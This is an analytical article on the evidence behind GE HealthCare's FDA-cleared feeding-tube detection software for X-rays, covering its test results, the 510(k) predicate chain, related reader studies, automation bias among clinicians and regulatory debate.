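It isn't clear how GE HealthCare handled missed tips in the average either. When the software marks no tip, there is no distance to measure, so researchers usually leave those images out. Wang, Hwang and colleagues say they measured the distance only where both the software and the experts had marked a tube. GE HealthCare probably did something similar, in which case the 1.8 mm average leaves out about 21 tips that the software missed.

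The summary doesn't give the number of tube tips for which the software's error was more than 1 or 2 cm, which would be more useful to a clinician than the average error. A 2 mm error almost never changes a decision about feeding, but a 3 cm error could make a tube that has barely entered the stomach look safely placed.

### Why 99.2% is not the rate for catching misplaced tubes

Murphy's news story gives the test's highest sensitivity, 99.2%, and its highest Dice score, 91.6%. The sensitivity is for detecting the tube, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the software catches 99.2% of misplaced tubes.

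The software found a tube in 99.2% of the images that contained one. Marking a tube in the right lung counted as a success, just as marking one in the stomach did. The software does not assess whether a tube is placed correctly, so its output can't be scored for catching misplaced tubes.

The 99.2% sensitivity doesn't establish how often the software *finds* misplaced tubes, because GE HealthCare reports neither the number of misplaced tubes nor any result for them. If 20 of the 710 tubes were misplaced and all six missed tubes were among them, the software would have found only 14 of those 20 (70%), and its overall sensitivity would still be 99.2%. It may also have found every misplaced tube.

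The software may be less accurate for misplaced tubes. These are rare, so an algorithm usually has few training examples of paths such as the one into a bronchus. The tracing itself was correct for the coiled tube in Park, Lee and colleagues' pilot, which is mildly reassuring, but that was only one tube, and the pilot tested another company's software.

Wang, Hwang and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. On the CLiP images, their system had a sensitivity of 90.5% for the presence of a tube and 73.8% for an abnormal position. GE HealthCare's software doesn't judge whether a tube's position is abnormal, so the 73.8% isn't a measure of its accuracy, but the difference between the two rates shows that using one in place of the other can be misleading.

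The test may also have been too small to show how well the software traces tubes in the airway. At the 1.9% rate from the intensive care study of 740 insertions, about 13 of the 710 tubes would have been in the airway. Even if the software had traced all 13 perfectly, its true success rate for such tubes could be as low as 75%. Researchers often add extra misplaced tubes to get a firmer answer, but the summary doesn't mention GE HealthCare doing so.

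Even a small test set can give separate results for different tube positions. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* gives separate AUCs for satisfactory, misplaced and bronchial tubes from only 355 images, though the interval for misplaced tubes is wide, at 0.71 to 0.83. For software that only marks the tube, the equivalent would be the share of airway tubes it found, the share it traced past the carina, and the error at their tips. A reader study would be needed to show whether clinicians then notice that such a tube is in the lung, and the summary doesn't report one.

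### Children and other groups

The summary doesn't report results for children separately or give the number of children in the test, although GE HealthCare presents use in children as a main advance of version 3.0. In its announcement, as printed by Imaging Technology News, the company says children's X-rays require "particular consideration of patient size, anatomy and imaging protocols", which is a good reason to report their results separately.

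The overall figures don't show whether sensitivity differed between children and adults, and the difference could be large. For example, if 70 of the 710 tubes were in children and all six missed tubes were among them, sensitivity would be 91% in children and 100% in adults. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published results don't rule it out.

An average error in millimetres is particularly hard to interpret when it combines adults and newborns. Marking the tip 1 cm from its true position is a minor error in an adult, but in a newborn it could place the marking in the stomach when the tip is in the oesophagus. Errors may also be smaller in newborns because the distances are shorter, or larger because the tubes are thinner.

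The summary also doesn't separate the results by type of tube, although the test included tubes with and without a radiopaque stripe. Some tubes without a stripe are visible because the whole tube is radiopaque. Others may be barely visible, and the software would probably do much worse on them. A hospital that buys mostly one type of tube can't tell from the summary how accurate the software was on that type.

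There are also no separate results for chest and abdominal X-rays, for the five sites, or for different manufacturers' machines. Abdominal images may not show the carina, which leaves a reader with one less landmark for judging the tube's position. If most of the errors came from one site, that would be a warning for hospitals with similar patients or equipment.

The FDA's draft guidance recommends that the labelling for AI devices (the information supplied to users) describe performance across important subgroups, including by patient age, clinical site and equipment. It also recommends disclosing known limitations, such as training data with only a few patients who had a rare form of a condition. A shortage of misplaced tubes would be a similar limitation. The draft isn't binding, and it covers labelling rather than the public summary, so GE HealthCare may have given these results to the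 FDA or to its customers. A hospital considering the software could reasonably ask for them.

### The missing pass marks

According to the summary, the results "met the defined passing criteria", so GE HealthCare evidently set targets for its primary and secondary endpoints (the main and additional results the test would measure). The summary doesn't include the endpoints or the targets, although the draft guidance recommends that a device's labelling include performance criteria set in advance.

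Without the targets, a reader can't tell whether the side port's specificity of 85.9% passed easily or narrowly. Three of the lower limits in the table are slightly above round numbers: 0.901 for the tip's specificity, 0.904 for the side port's sensitivity and 0.801 for its specificity. These would fit lower-limit targets of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, all narrowly met, but that could easily be a coincidence.

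## What the FDA reviewed and what clearance means

To get 510(k) clearance, GE HealthCare had to show that its software is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the new device works differently, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company did not have to show that the software makes tube feeding safer.

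Approval is a harder test than clearance, and the FDA applies it mainly to Class III devices, the riskiest kind, such as replacement heart valves. Their makers have to show that the devices themselves are safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The enteric tube algorithm is a Class II (moderate-risk) device. If a moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its maker can use the De Novo route, and later devices can use that device as their predicate.

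In its April letter, the FDA reminded GE HealthCare of a rule on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars companies from using a clearance to suggest official approval. Others use the terms loosely. For example, Mesko (2026) uses "approved" in the title of *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* but notes that most of the devices came through the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96% of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list came through that route.

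The FDA normally reviews evidence submitted by the company rather than testing devices itself. GE HealthCare's submission included a risk analysis, software tests and a check that the new algorithm worked properly within the AMX Navigate's existing software. The company also lists "simulated use testing" but gives no results for it. Only the 954-image test has published figures.

The review took 166 days. The FDA's goal for a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, so reviewers probably asked GE HealthCare for more information at least once. The time was not unusual for this suite, since the FDA's database shows that the agency took 185 days to review the collapsed-lung software it cleared in 2023.

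GE HealthCare's statement of intended use is almost a copy of the FDA's definition of product code QIH, which RegDataLab's *510(k) K253502* reproduces. The phrase "clinical and/or artificial data" comes from that definition, so it isn't evidence that GE HealthCare trained the algorithm on artificial tubes. The definition broadly covers software that provides "automated radiological image processing and analysis tools", so two products can share that intended use and do quite different things.

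### From a heart scan to a feeding tube

GE HealthCare's predicate for the enteric tube algorithm was its own breathing-tube algorithm, K211161, which the FDA cleared in October 2021. That algorithm's predicate was QLAB, a program that measures the heart on ultrasound scans. The FDA's database lists Philips as the maker of QLAB and December 2019 as its clearance date.

Innolitics' *QLAB Advanced Quantification Software* reproduces the Philips file. GE HealthCare compared its software with a version of QLAB that outlines the right ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the lungs, and calculates its volume. Philips had compared that version with a 2018 one that outlined chambers on the left side of the heart.

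| Device | Image | What the software marks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLAB (K191647, 2019) | Heart ultrasound | Right ventricle | Distances, volumes and the share of blood pumped out |
| Breathing-tube algorithm (K211161, 2021) | Chest X-ray | Breathing tube, tip and carina | Vertical distance from tip to carina |
| Enteric tube algorithm (K253502, 2026) | Chest or abdominal X-ray | Feeding tube, tip, side port, diaphragm and airways | Nothing |

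In 2021, GE HealthCare argued that the change from heart ultrasound to chest X-ray did not affect safety. It said both programs use deep learning to identify and then measure a structure, and trained professionals use the results. This reasonably describes what the programs have in common, but it has little to do with the consequences of an error. A slightly wrong heart volume can harm patients in different ways than a breathing tube marked in the wrong place.

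By 2026, the comparison no longer included measurement, and GE HealthCare had added the abdomen and children. The company still concluded that the new algorithm has "the same technological characteristics" as the breathing-tube algorithm. That is fair if it means that both are fixed neural networks that draw marks on X-rays and send a copy to the PACS.

Philips's QLAB also lets users correct an outline before accepting the measurement, a safeguard that GE HealthCare does not describe for either tube algorithm. Philips reported no clinical testing, but it did report that health professionals in its validation could tell which outlines needed correcting. An outside study that Philips cited found that the software's outlines needed no changes in a third of patients and minor changes in the rest. Philips therefore had some evidence that users notice a bad outline, while GE HealthCare's summaries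 for the tube algorithms include no similar result.

Each 510(k) compares a device with its predicate, so nobody had to compare feeding-tube software directly with heart software. Several modest steps can add up to a large change. The chain does not make the enteric tube algorithm unsafe, but it provides almost no evidence that the algorithm is safe. QLAB's accuracy on hearts doesn't show that the new algorithm can detect feeding tubes, and an adults-only breathing-tube algorithm doesn't show that feeding-tube software works in newborns. Evidence for feeding tubes and for newborns has to come from the new algorithm's own test.

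### How the breathing-tube algorithm did

GE HealthCare also concluded that the enteric tube algorithm "performs as well as the predicate device". That is hard to check against the breathing-tube results as Innolitics reproduces them. The breathing-tube algorithm detected tubes with a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 100%. It successfully located the tip in 95.2% of cases and the carina in 98.5%, and successfully measured the distance in 98.5%.

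GE HealthCare wrote only that the test had "a sufficient number of images", but the five reported success rates appear to be based on 336 images. All five match whole numbers of images out of 336, and the intervals around them are as wide as expected for a sample of that size. If 336 is right, the software missed two breathing tubes and failed to locate 16 tips. The number of images without a breathing tube is unknown.

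The same arithmetic explains the surprisingly high figure of 0.988 that GE HealthCare labels "DICE". The figure corresponds to 332 of 336, and the company calls it a success rate, so it is probably the share of tubes whose Dice score passed some threshold. It shouldn't be compared with the average Dice score of 0.911 that the company reports for feeding tubes.

On the measures that match, the two algorithms have almost the same sensitivity, but the enteric tube algorithm has a lower specificity (97.5%). This isn't a bad result, because feeding tubes are longer, thinner and harder to follow. The two studies used different images and tested different tasks, so "as well as" can only mean that each algorithm did its own task well enough.

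### What GE HealthCare claimed each time

The suite has four main clearances, and the evidence in each file depends on what GE HealthCare wanted to claim. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite* is the source for the 2019 collapsed-lung product, and Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* is the source for the 2023 one.

| Clearance | Claim | FDA category | Predicate | Main test |
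|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, K183182 | Flags a possible collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks sooner | Triage (QFM) | HealthPNX, from Zebra Medical Vision | Standalone, 804 images |
| 2021, K211161 | Marks a breathing tube and measures its distance from the carina | Image processing (QIH) | QLAB | Standalone, probably 336 images with a tube |
| 2023, K223491 | Helps a clinician detect and locate a collapsed lung | Detection and diagnosis (QBS) | BoneView, which detects fractures | Standalone, 804 images; reader study, 10 readers and 400 images |
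| 2026, K253502 | Marks a feeding tube and nearby anatomy | Image processing (QIH) | Breathing-tube algorithm | Standalone, 954 images |

The two collapsed-lung clearances are the clearest example. Both files report a test on 804 images, with an AUC of 0.961 and a sensitivity of 84.3%. Specificity was 93.5% in 2019 and 93.2% in 2023, a difference of one image among the 428 without a collapsed lung. GE HealthCare almost certainly tested nearly the same algorithm on the same X-rays both times.

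The product changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019, the software could move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue, but the rules for triage software do not allow it to mark a location on the original image. Staff at the X-ray machine did not get a message until 15 minutes after the exam closed, and the message listed the prioritised cases without any diagnostic information. In 2023, GE HealthCare wanted clinicians to see the suspected lung collapse and use the result while reading the X-ray.

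That claim put the software in a category with stricter FDA rules, called special controls. For detection and diagnosis software, these rules require evidence that people similar to the intended users read images better with the device than without it. For triage software, the company has to show effective triage, such as a shorter wait before someone reviews an urgent image.

The special controls for image processing software are much lighter, listing only voluntary technical standards for image files and for a test pattern used to check displays. The FDA can still ask for performance data, and GE HealthCare evidently supplied some, but the controls don't require a reader study. This probably explains why the enteric tube file doesn't include one.

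The detection and diagnosis category covers fractures, lesions and other "disease-specific findings". A feeding tube is not a disease, so software that only traces one fits more naturally under image processing. Labelling a tube "misplaced" would be a stronger claim and would probably require different evidence. This gives GE HealthCare a second plausible reason, besides the anatomy, for leaving out an assessment of whether the tube is correctly placed.

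The categories may not seem so distinct to a nurse at the bedside. Whether the software is marking a collapsed lung or a feeding tube, the nurse sees a coloured overlay on the same screen and has to make a decision. GE HealthCare had to test how the collapsed-lung overlay affects that decision, but apparently did not have to do the same for the feeding-tube overlay.

### What the 2023 reader study found

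The ten readers were radiologists, emergency doctors, internal medicine doctors and nurse practitioners. They looked for collapsed lungs on 400 of the 804 X-rays. GE HealthCare compared their results with and without the software:

| Measure | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 76.8% | 91.3% |
| Sensitivity | 67.4% | 83.7% |
| Specificity | 76.6% | 89.0% |

These gains are large, but radiologists improved little. Their AUC rose by 2.4 percentage points (interval −1.0 to 5.7), so they may not have benefited at all. The other readers improved by 17.5 points. Nurse practitioners improved most, by 24.1 points, but the interval is wide (1.2 to 47.0), presumably because there were only a few of them.

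When readers used the software, their sensitivity was almost the same as the 84.3% it achieved in the standalone test, and their specificity was slightly lower than its 93.2%. The comparison is rough because the readers saw only about half the images, but it suggests that many of them largely followed the software. Readers who follow it benefit when it is right but also repeat its mistakes.

The study gives some reason to expect that markings would help less experienced readers of feeding-tube X-rays more than they would help radiologists. The gain may not be the same size, though, because readers using the collapsed-lung software see what it has found, while those using the enteric tube algorithm must still judge whether the tube's path is safe.

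According to the collapsed-lung files, the software found 84.3% of collapses overall, but 96.3% of large ones and only 75.0% of small ones. The enteric tube summary has no similar breakdown, so it would not reveal a difference like this.

### The criticism of AI device evidence

Critics object that the FDA clears many AI devices without evidence that patients benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications linked to every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

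Two possible explanations don't come close to accounting for a figure as low as three. The search probably missed some trials, because a trial's registration may not mention the device's commercial name. Many of the devices also do fairly minor jobs, such as cleaning up an image, and testing their effect on deaths or readmissions would be a poor use of money.

An audit of 691 devices, summarised by IntuitionLabs, found that companies often left out basic facts about their tests, including the study design and the number of patients or images. These omissions are weaker evidence about the tests themselves. According to Carey in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the FDA publishes summaries but withholds most of what companies submit. A detail missing from a summary may therefore have been in the application, but a hospital choosing a product still lacks it.

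By this standard, GE HealthCare's enteric tube summary is better than many because it gives the number of images, the number of sites and the range of ages. But the test was retrospective, using existing X-rays, and did not measure any effect on patients.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) similarly criticizes most imaging models for learning from retrospective data alone. It says many radiology practices report that AI works less well than expected on their own patients. RSNA also warns that AI failures, unlike a broken X-ray machine, can go unnoticed because a missed finding looks the same as a normal result. Recalls are therefore a poor measure of how often such software fails, since a manufacturer can recall a product only for a fault that somebody has noticed.

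There is particularly little evidence on children within Critical Care Suite. GE HealthCare's first three clearances covered only adults or adult-sized patients, so their tests provide no evidence for using the software from the fourth clearance in children.

### The reply

Manufacturers and others who defend lighter evidence requirements mainly argue that Class II devices carry moderate risk, that a clinician still reads the image, and that large studies are expensive to repeat whenever a company improves its software.

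In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a 2026 post, the Australian-founded radiology AI company Harrison.ai argues for relying mainly on standalone tests. The company says reader studies are costly and often unlike real practice, and that a well-designed standalone test can be enough because clinicians routinely check the software's output.

A reader study takes a lot of work. If GE HealthCare's ten readers each read all 400 X-rays with and without the software, they made 8,000 readings. Repeating that for every small update would be wasteful and could discourage a company from fixing a known weakness. An outcome trial would be even harder. Feed rarely goes into a patient's lungs, so a trial would need many thousands of tubes to show that software had prevented it.

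The argument about clinicians is less convincing, partly because GE HealthCare's own figures show that readers without the software missed about a third of the collapsed lungs. Readers who miss that many can't be relied on to catch the ones the software misses.

Users can check the enteric tube algorithm more easily than most diagnostic software, because anyone can compare the coloured line it draws with the pale line of the tube on the X-ray. But this check works best when the tube is easy to see, which is when staff need the software least. If the tube is faint in the abdomen, a nurse may be unable to tell that the marked tip is 3 cm out.

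A reader study is a reasonable middle option between a standalone test and a trial of patient outcomes. It requires no new patients, and GE HealthCare had already run one for the same suite.

### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from an AI vendor. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, counts 331 authorisations in 2025, the most in any year. Each entry is an authorisation rather than a product, so a suite like GE HealthCare's can have several entries.

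The enteric tube algorithm belongs to a common category, QIH. Carey reports that QIH accounted for 58 of the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025, more than any other code. Its light special controls may partly explain this, but the category is also broad enough to include many ordinary imaging tools.

The FDA has tried to make updates easier through predetermined change control plans. It issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and another final version in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can choose whether to propose a plan. With a plan for the enteric tube algorithm, GE HealthCare might have been able to retrain the network on more coiled tubes, for example, and release the new version once it passed tests the FDA had already agreed to.

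In 2026, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* also created a Class II device type for radiology software that takes measurements and has such a plan. The enteric tube algorithm wouldn't fit that type because it takes no measurements and has no plan.

Monitoring after release still depends heavily on people noticing and reporting problems. GE HealthCare has to report certain malfunctions, as well as serious injuries and deaths that its software may have caused or contributed to. But if a nurse misreads an overlay and starts a feed into the lung, the hospital may record a feeding error and never connect it with the software. RSNA wants hospitals, radiologists and manufacturers to report drops in performance directly to the FDA. It also wants change control plans to be compulsory.

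The agency's most recent proposals are about generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to get views on how to evaluate such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be.

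The paper doesn't cover the enteric tube algorithm because it isn't generative, but those two questions apply well to it. The algorithm has very little independence because a clinician makes the decision, but a wrong output could contribute to a death. Its Class II label alone doesn't indicate both of these facts.

### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies skip the 510(k) for some new radiology AI if they already had a clearance for the same type of device. In exchange, the companies would monitor their products after release, train users and disclose more information. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency took comments until 27 February 2026 and refused the petition in a letter dated 1 April.

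Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the comments opposed the idea. RSNA argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next, because the patients, images and diseases differ. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reported that members who answered its request for feedback put patient safety first and worried about a partial exemption, though they expected most manufacturers to act in good faith.

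The FDA agreed that an earlier clearance does not show that a company will test its next device properly. It rejected the petition's claim that users can readily spot harmful changes in the software. A clinician may not learn the true diagnosis until a wrong output has led to a mistake.

As evidence, the agency noted that over several years it had put on hold every application under one detection or diagnosis product code. In each case, the reasons included problems with how the company had tested its device or with the results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software.

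Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if every applicant falls short, the FDA should reconsider its expectations. That may be right, and the FDA could help by publishing the most common faults. But the holds count against the petition, because experienced companies were still submitting tests that reviewers found inadequate. The holds also suggest that a 510(k) is not a formality.

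Granting the petition would not have spared GE HealthCare this review, because the petition did not cover QIH. It covered four types of detection, diagnosis and triage software, including the categories of the suite's two collapsed-lung products. The FDA cleared the enteric tube algorithm 13 days after refusing the petition.

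## What is known about the effect on care

Nobody seems to have published a study of the enteric tube algorithm in clinical use, and GE HealthCare's summary for the FDA (2026) describes only the standalone test.

Evidence from hospitals may take years to appear. *Waiting To Inhale*, an article on GE's website (Nelson and Stowe, 2021), reports that the company distributed its breathing-tube algorithm to more than 200 hospitals during the pandemic. More than three years later, Novak (2025) published a study of how AI affects frontline clinicians' reading of breathing-tube X-rays, and described it as the first known study of its kind.

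That study and an earlier one from Glasgow provide useful indirect evidence. Both used stored X-rays from NHS hospitals, so neither affected patient care.

### Two NHS reader studies

Novak's study, the larger of the two, tested GE HealthCare's own breathing-tube overlay. Eighteen clinicians from four hospitals read 400 X-rays of adults, then read them again with the overlay four weeks later. They judged whether each tube was too high, too low or correctly placed (3 to 7 cm above the carina). GE HealthCare ran the images through its software, and some of its staff contributed to the study. Novak has also worked as a paid consultant for the company, but according to the paper, the researchers analysed the data independently.

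The Glasgow study, *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, is closer in subject because it tested AI for feeding tubes. Five junior emergency doctors looked at 335 X-rays and decided whether it was safe to feed each patient. A month later they repeated the task with the AI's probabilities of a satisfactory, misplaced or bronchial tube shown above each image. Three radiologists supplied the right answers. The company Bering, which employed three of the researchers, paid for part of the work.

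| | Breathing tubes (Novak) | Feeding tubes (Glasgow study) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 399 | 335 |
| Misplaced tubes | 190 (48%) | 139 (41%), including 25 in the bronchi |
| What the software displayed | Tube, tip, carina and the distance between the last two | Three probabilities |
| Accuracy without AI | 73.6% | 69% |
| Accuracy with AI | 77.4% | 78% |
| Most serious errors | Readers correctly classified 79.3% of critically misplaced tubes without AI and 89.0% with it | Doctors judged five bronchial tubes safe without AI and none with it |

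In Novak's study, most of the gain on critically misplaced tubes came from those that were far too high. Readers classified 52.0% of these correctly without the overlay and 77.5% with it. For tubes that were far too low, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 93.1%, probably because readers were already good at spotting them.

Even with a distance on the screen and a simple rule for interpreting it, the readers were wrong more than a fifth of the time. Many of these errors may have involved tubes close to the 3 cm or 7 cm limit, where a few millimetres change the answer. The enteric tube algorithm gives no distance, so readers get less help from it. However, the worst feeding-tube error is a tube that follows a bronchus, which should be easier to see than a difference of a few millimetres in height.

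The Glasgow result on bronchial tubes is encouraging but not very certain, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 14% even with no errors on 25 tubes. The improvement in the doctors' agreement with the radiologists was borderline statistically significant. In both studies, readers always saw the X-rays without AI first, so familiarity may explain some of the gain, although Novak found no sign that readers improved as they went along.

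The Glasgow software estimated the probability that a feeding tube was in a bronchus, and a high probability gave the doctor a direct reason not to feed the patient. GE HealthCare's overlay instead shows a coloured line that the doctor has to interpret, so the Glasgow figures can't be used to predict its effect.

There is little evidence about nurses, who will be among the main users. The Glasgow study included no nurses. In Novak's study, accuracy among advanced nurse practitioners rose from 67.9% to 70.9%, but the intervals ran from about 22% to 100%, so the result is almost meaningless. Work on collapsed lungs is a little more helpful. According to *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, AI improved detection across readers of varied experience, including radiographers and recently qualified doctors.

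Chhetri and colleagues, who cite the Glasgow study, conclude that the evidence does not yet support AI as the only check on a feeding tube. GE HealthCare doesn't propose using its software that way.

### GE HealthCare's claims for its collapsed-lung software

GE HealthCare said in 2023 that, with the suite's collapsed-lung algorithm, reporting times for clinically important collapses fell by 57% and clinicians' detection of small ones rose by 17.7%.

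The 57% reduction comes from a conference abstract by Bera (2022), *Real World Performance of a PACS Integrated Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm*. Researchers in Cleveland reviewed about 27,400 X-rays from 2020 and 2021, some from machines with the AI and some from machines without it. They measured the time from an X-ray's arrival in the PACS to the start of the radiologist's dictation. For one group of patients, the median was 148 minutes with an AI flag and 345 minutes without.

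That narrow group consisted of patients with a clinically important collapse whose doctors had ordered a routine X-ray that arrived between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. The on-call doctor did not normally read routine X-rays during those hours. An AI flag put the image on the on-call list, so much of the time saved came from moving it to a queue that someone was reading. The enteric tube algorithm can't do this, because its tag records only that a tube is present.

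The full paper came out in October 2024. Hall (2024), in *AI Bolsters Sensitivity for Pneumothorax on CXR and Significantly Reduces Reporting Time*, reports smaller reductions for the other groups:

| Collapsed lungs | 2022 abstract, with and without AI | 2024 paper, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 104 and 260 minutes (60% less) | 100 and 186 minutes (46% less) |
| Urgent orders | 44 and 202 minutes (78% less) | 65 and 92 minutes (29% less) |
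| Routine orders, on-call hours | 148 and 345 minutes (57% less) | 148 and 345 minutes (57% less) |

In the abstract, the times with AI covered only collapses the software flagged. The paper may also have included collapses the software missed, which would explain some of the difference. But the times without AI changed a lot too, so the researchers probably also changed how they selected the comparison group. GE HealthCare could not have known the later figures in 2023. Anyone quoting the 57% now should add that the overall reduction was 46%.

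The X-ray machines with AI were in intensive care, while those without it also served other wards and the emergency department, according to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting*. Some of the difference in reporting times could therefore reflect how quickly radiologists read X-rays from each department. The study didn't measure how soon patients received treatment.

In Cleveland the software found only 60% of collapsed lungs (89% of the moderate and large ones), compared with 84.3% in the standalone test for the FDA. The Cleveland patients may have had more small collapses, and the researchers took the radiologists' reports as the truth, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop is a good reason not to assume that the enteric tube algorithm will find 99.2% of tubes on a real ward.

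The source of the 17.7% is harder to identify. GE HealthCare cites its 2023 FDA file, which describes the study with ten readers. In the copy that Innolitics publishes, the readers' AUC for small collapses rose by 17.6 percentage points and their sensitivity by 18.7, but 17.7 does not appear. The company may have rounded the AUC figure differently. If so, "detection" is a loose description, because the AUC also depends on how readers score X-rays without a collapse. The claim is still about the right size, since sensitivity rose by slightly more.

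### How the overlay could help or harm

The overlay is unlikely to make reading an X-ray much faster. In Novak's study, readers took 35.7 seconds per X-ray without AI and 36.0 seconds with it. Any time saved would have to come from getting a useful reading earlier, at the bedside, instead of waiting for a radiologist.

The most plausible benefit is that misplaced tubes are corrected earlier. If a nurse sees the line enter a bronchus, she can withdraw the tube at once, and the radiographer may still be there to X-ray its replacement. The hospital doesn't need to change its rules for this, because nobody needs a radiologist's permission to stop using a tube that looks wrong.

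Whether the overlay leads to earlier feeding depends on who can approve the tube for use. If the ward has to wait for a formal report, the overlay saves time only if it leads the radiologist to read the image sooner. If a trained nurse or doctor can approve the tube, the overlay may help that person decide more quickly. It may also encourage staff to start the feed before anyone qualified has read the X-ray.

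The overlay could reduce repeat X-rays if it helps readers see faint tube tips that would otherwise lead them to request another image, though missed tips would offset some of that gain.

False markings can delay feeding too. If the software wrongly draws the tube bending towards a bronchus, staff might remove a correctly placed tube. The patient then misses feed and needs another blind placement, which could put the tube in the airway. The Glasgow doctors rejected fewer correctly placed tubes with AI, 46 instead of 65, so software can also reduce this problem.

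### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For the overlay, this would mean trusting the coloured line over the X-ray beneath it. A reader could also make the subtler mistake of assuming that a tube is safe because the line marks it correctly.

The Glasgow results suggest that the doctors relied heavily on the AI. On its own, the model identified 73% of the unsafe tubes and correctly classified 83% of the safe ones. With 139 misplaced tubes and 196 correct ones, its overall accuracy was about 79%, almost the same as the doctors' 78% with its help. In GE HealthCare's 2023 reader study, the software alone also performed about as well as readers using it. Similar averages don't prove that readers copied the software's answers, since they could have made different mistakes at a similar rate.

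Novak's study has more direct evidence of unwarranted confidence. With the overlay, readers were generally more confident when they were right, but they were also slightly more likely to report high confidence or certainty when they wrongly called a well-placed tube misplaced. A mistake is worse when the reader is confident, because they are less likely to ask a colleague.

Neither study set out to measure automation bias. One way to measure it is to record each reader's answer before and after they see the AI's output for the same image. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* describes six intensive care doctors who gave an answer, saw the AI's heat map, and then gave a final answer. With this design, researchers can count how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

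A good experiment on the enteric tube algorithm would include overlays with known mistakes, such as a line that stops before the tube's real tip or continues past it. It would also need correct overlays of tubes in the lung. If readers approve those tubes more often with the overlay than without it, the software is doing harm even though its markings are right.

### What might happen in 1,000 placements

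Suppose a hospital places 1,000 feeding tubes and 20 of them (2%) go into the airway. That rate is close to the 1.9% in the intensive care study of 740 insertions, but it is probably too high for a whole hospital. In the X-ray collection used in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, 3.0% of feeding tubes were in an abnormal position, and only some of those would have been in the airway.

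Suppose also that one clinician reads each X-ray, no other check catches mistakes, and without the overlay the clinician wrongly approves 10% of feeding tubes that are in the airway. The Glasgow study is only a rough guide to this rate. Its five errors give a rate of 4% if they were single decisions, out of the 125 that five doctors made about 25 tubes in a bronchus, or 20% if they were five different tubes that the doctors as a group got wrong.

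Without the overlay, staff would then feed 20 × 0.10 = 2 patients through a tube in the airway. With the overlay, the number depends on the share of airway tubes that the software traces correctly (*s*), the clinician's error rate when the trace is correct (*e*₁), and the clinician's error rate when the trace is faulty or missing (*e*₂).

Airway tubes wrongly approved = 20 × [*s* × *e*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *e*₂]

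All the error rates below are invented to show how the result changes:

| Effect of the overlay on the reader | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | Wrongly approved if *s* = 95% | Wrongly approved if *s* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the tube's path easier to see | 4% | 15% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Makes no difference | 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Draws attention to the tip and away from the path | 12% | 40% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

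Improving the software from 95% to 99% changes the result by at most about 0.2 tubes, while changing how clinicians respond to the overlay changes it by almost two tubes. A standalone test involves no clinicians, so it can estimate *s* but not *e*₁ or *e*₂. GE HealthCare's published results don't include *s* for airway tubes.

The overlay could also change how often clinicians reject safe tubes. This example assumes for simplicity that the other 980 tubes are all safe to use and that clinicians wrongly reject 10% of them without the overlay, which delays feeding for 98 patients. If staff replaced all 98 tubes, about two of the new ones would go into the airway at the same 2% rate. An overlay that lowered the rejection rate to 7% would spare about 29 patients the delay, while one that raised it to 12% would delay feeding for about 20 more.

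Directly proving a benefit would take a very large trial because feeding tubes in the airway are rarely approved by mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in these errors from two per 1,000 placements to one, a trial would need about 23,500 placements in each group. A reader study could measure error rates in a few weeks by including X-rays of a hundred tubes known to be in the airway, but its readers would work without the interruptions of a real ward.

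### What a hospital would need to check

A single hospital can't run a trial that size, but it can check whether the software works on its own X-rays and whether staff use it sensibly. Local results can be disappointing. Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024), in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, found that their models did worse on 303 X-rays from their own hospital's intensive care database than on a public collection.

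The hospital could start with the tubes it buys, testing each common type separately, especially thin ones and those without a radiopaque stripe, and including nasojejunal tubes if it uses them. Even with no failures on a hundred X-rays of one type, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Failures matter most when the tube is in the airway, but an ordinary sample will contain very few of these cases, so the hospital should add past ones from its incident reports and image archive.

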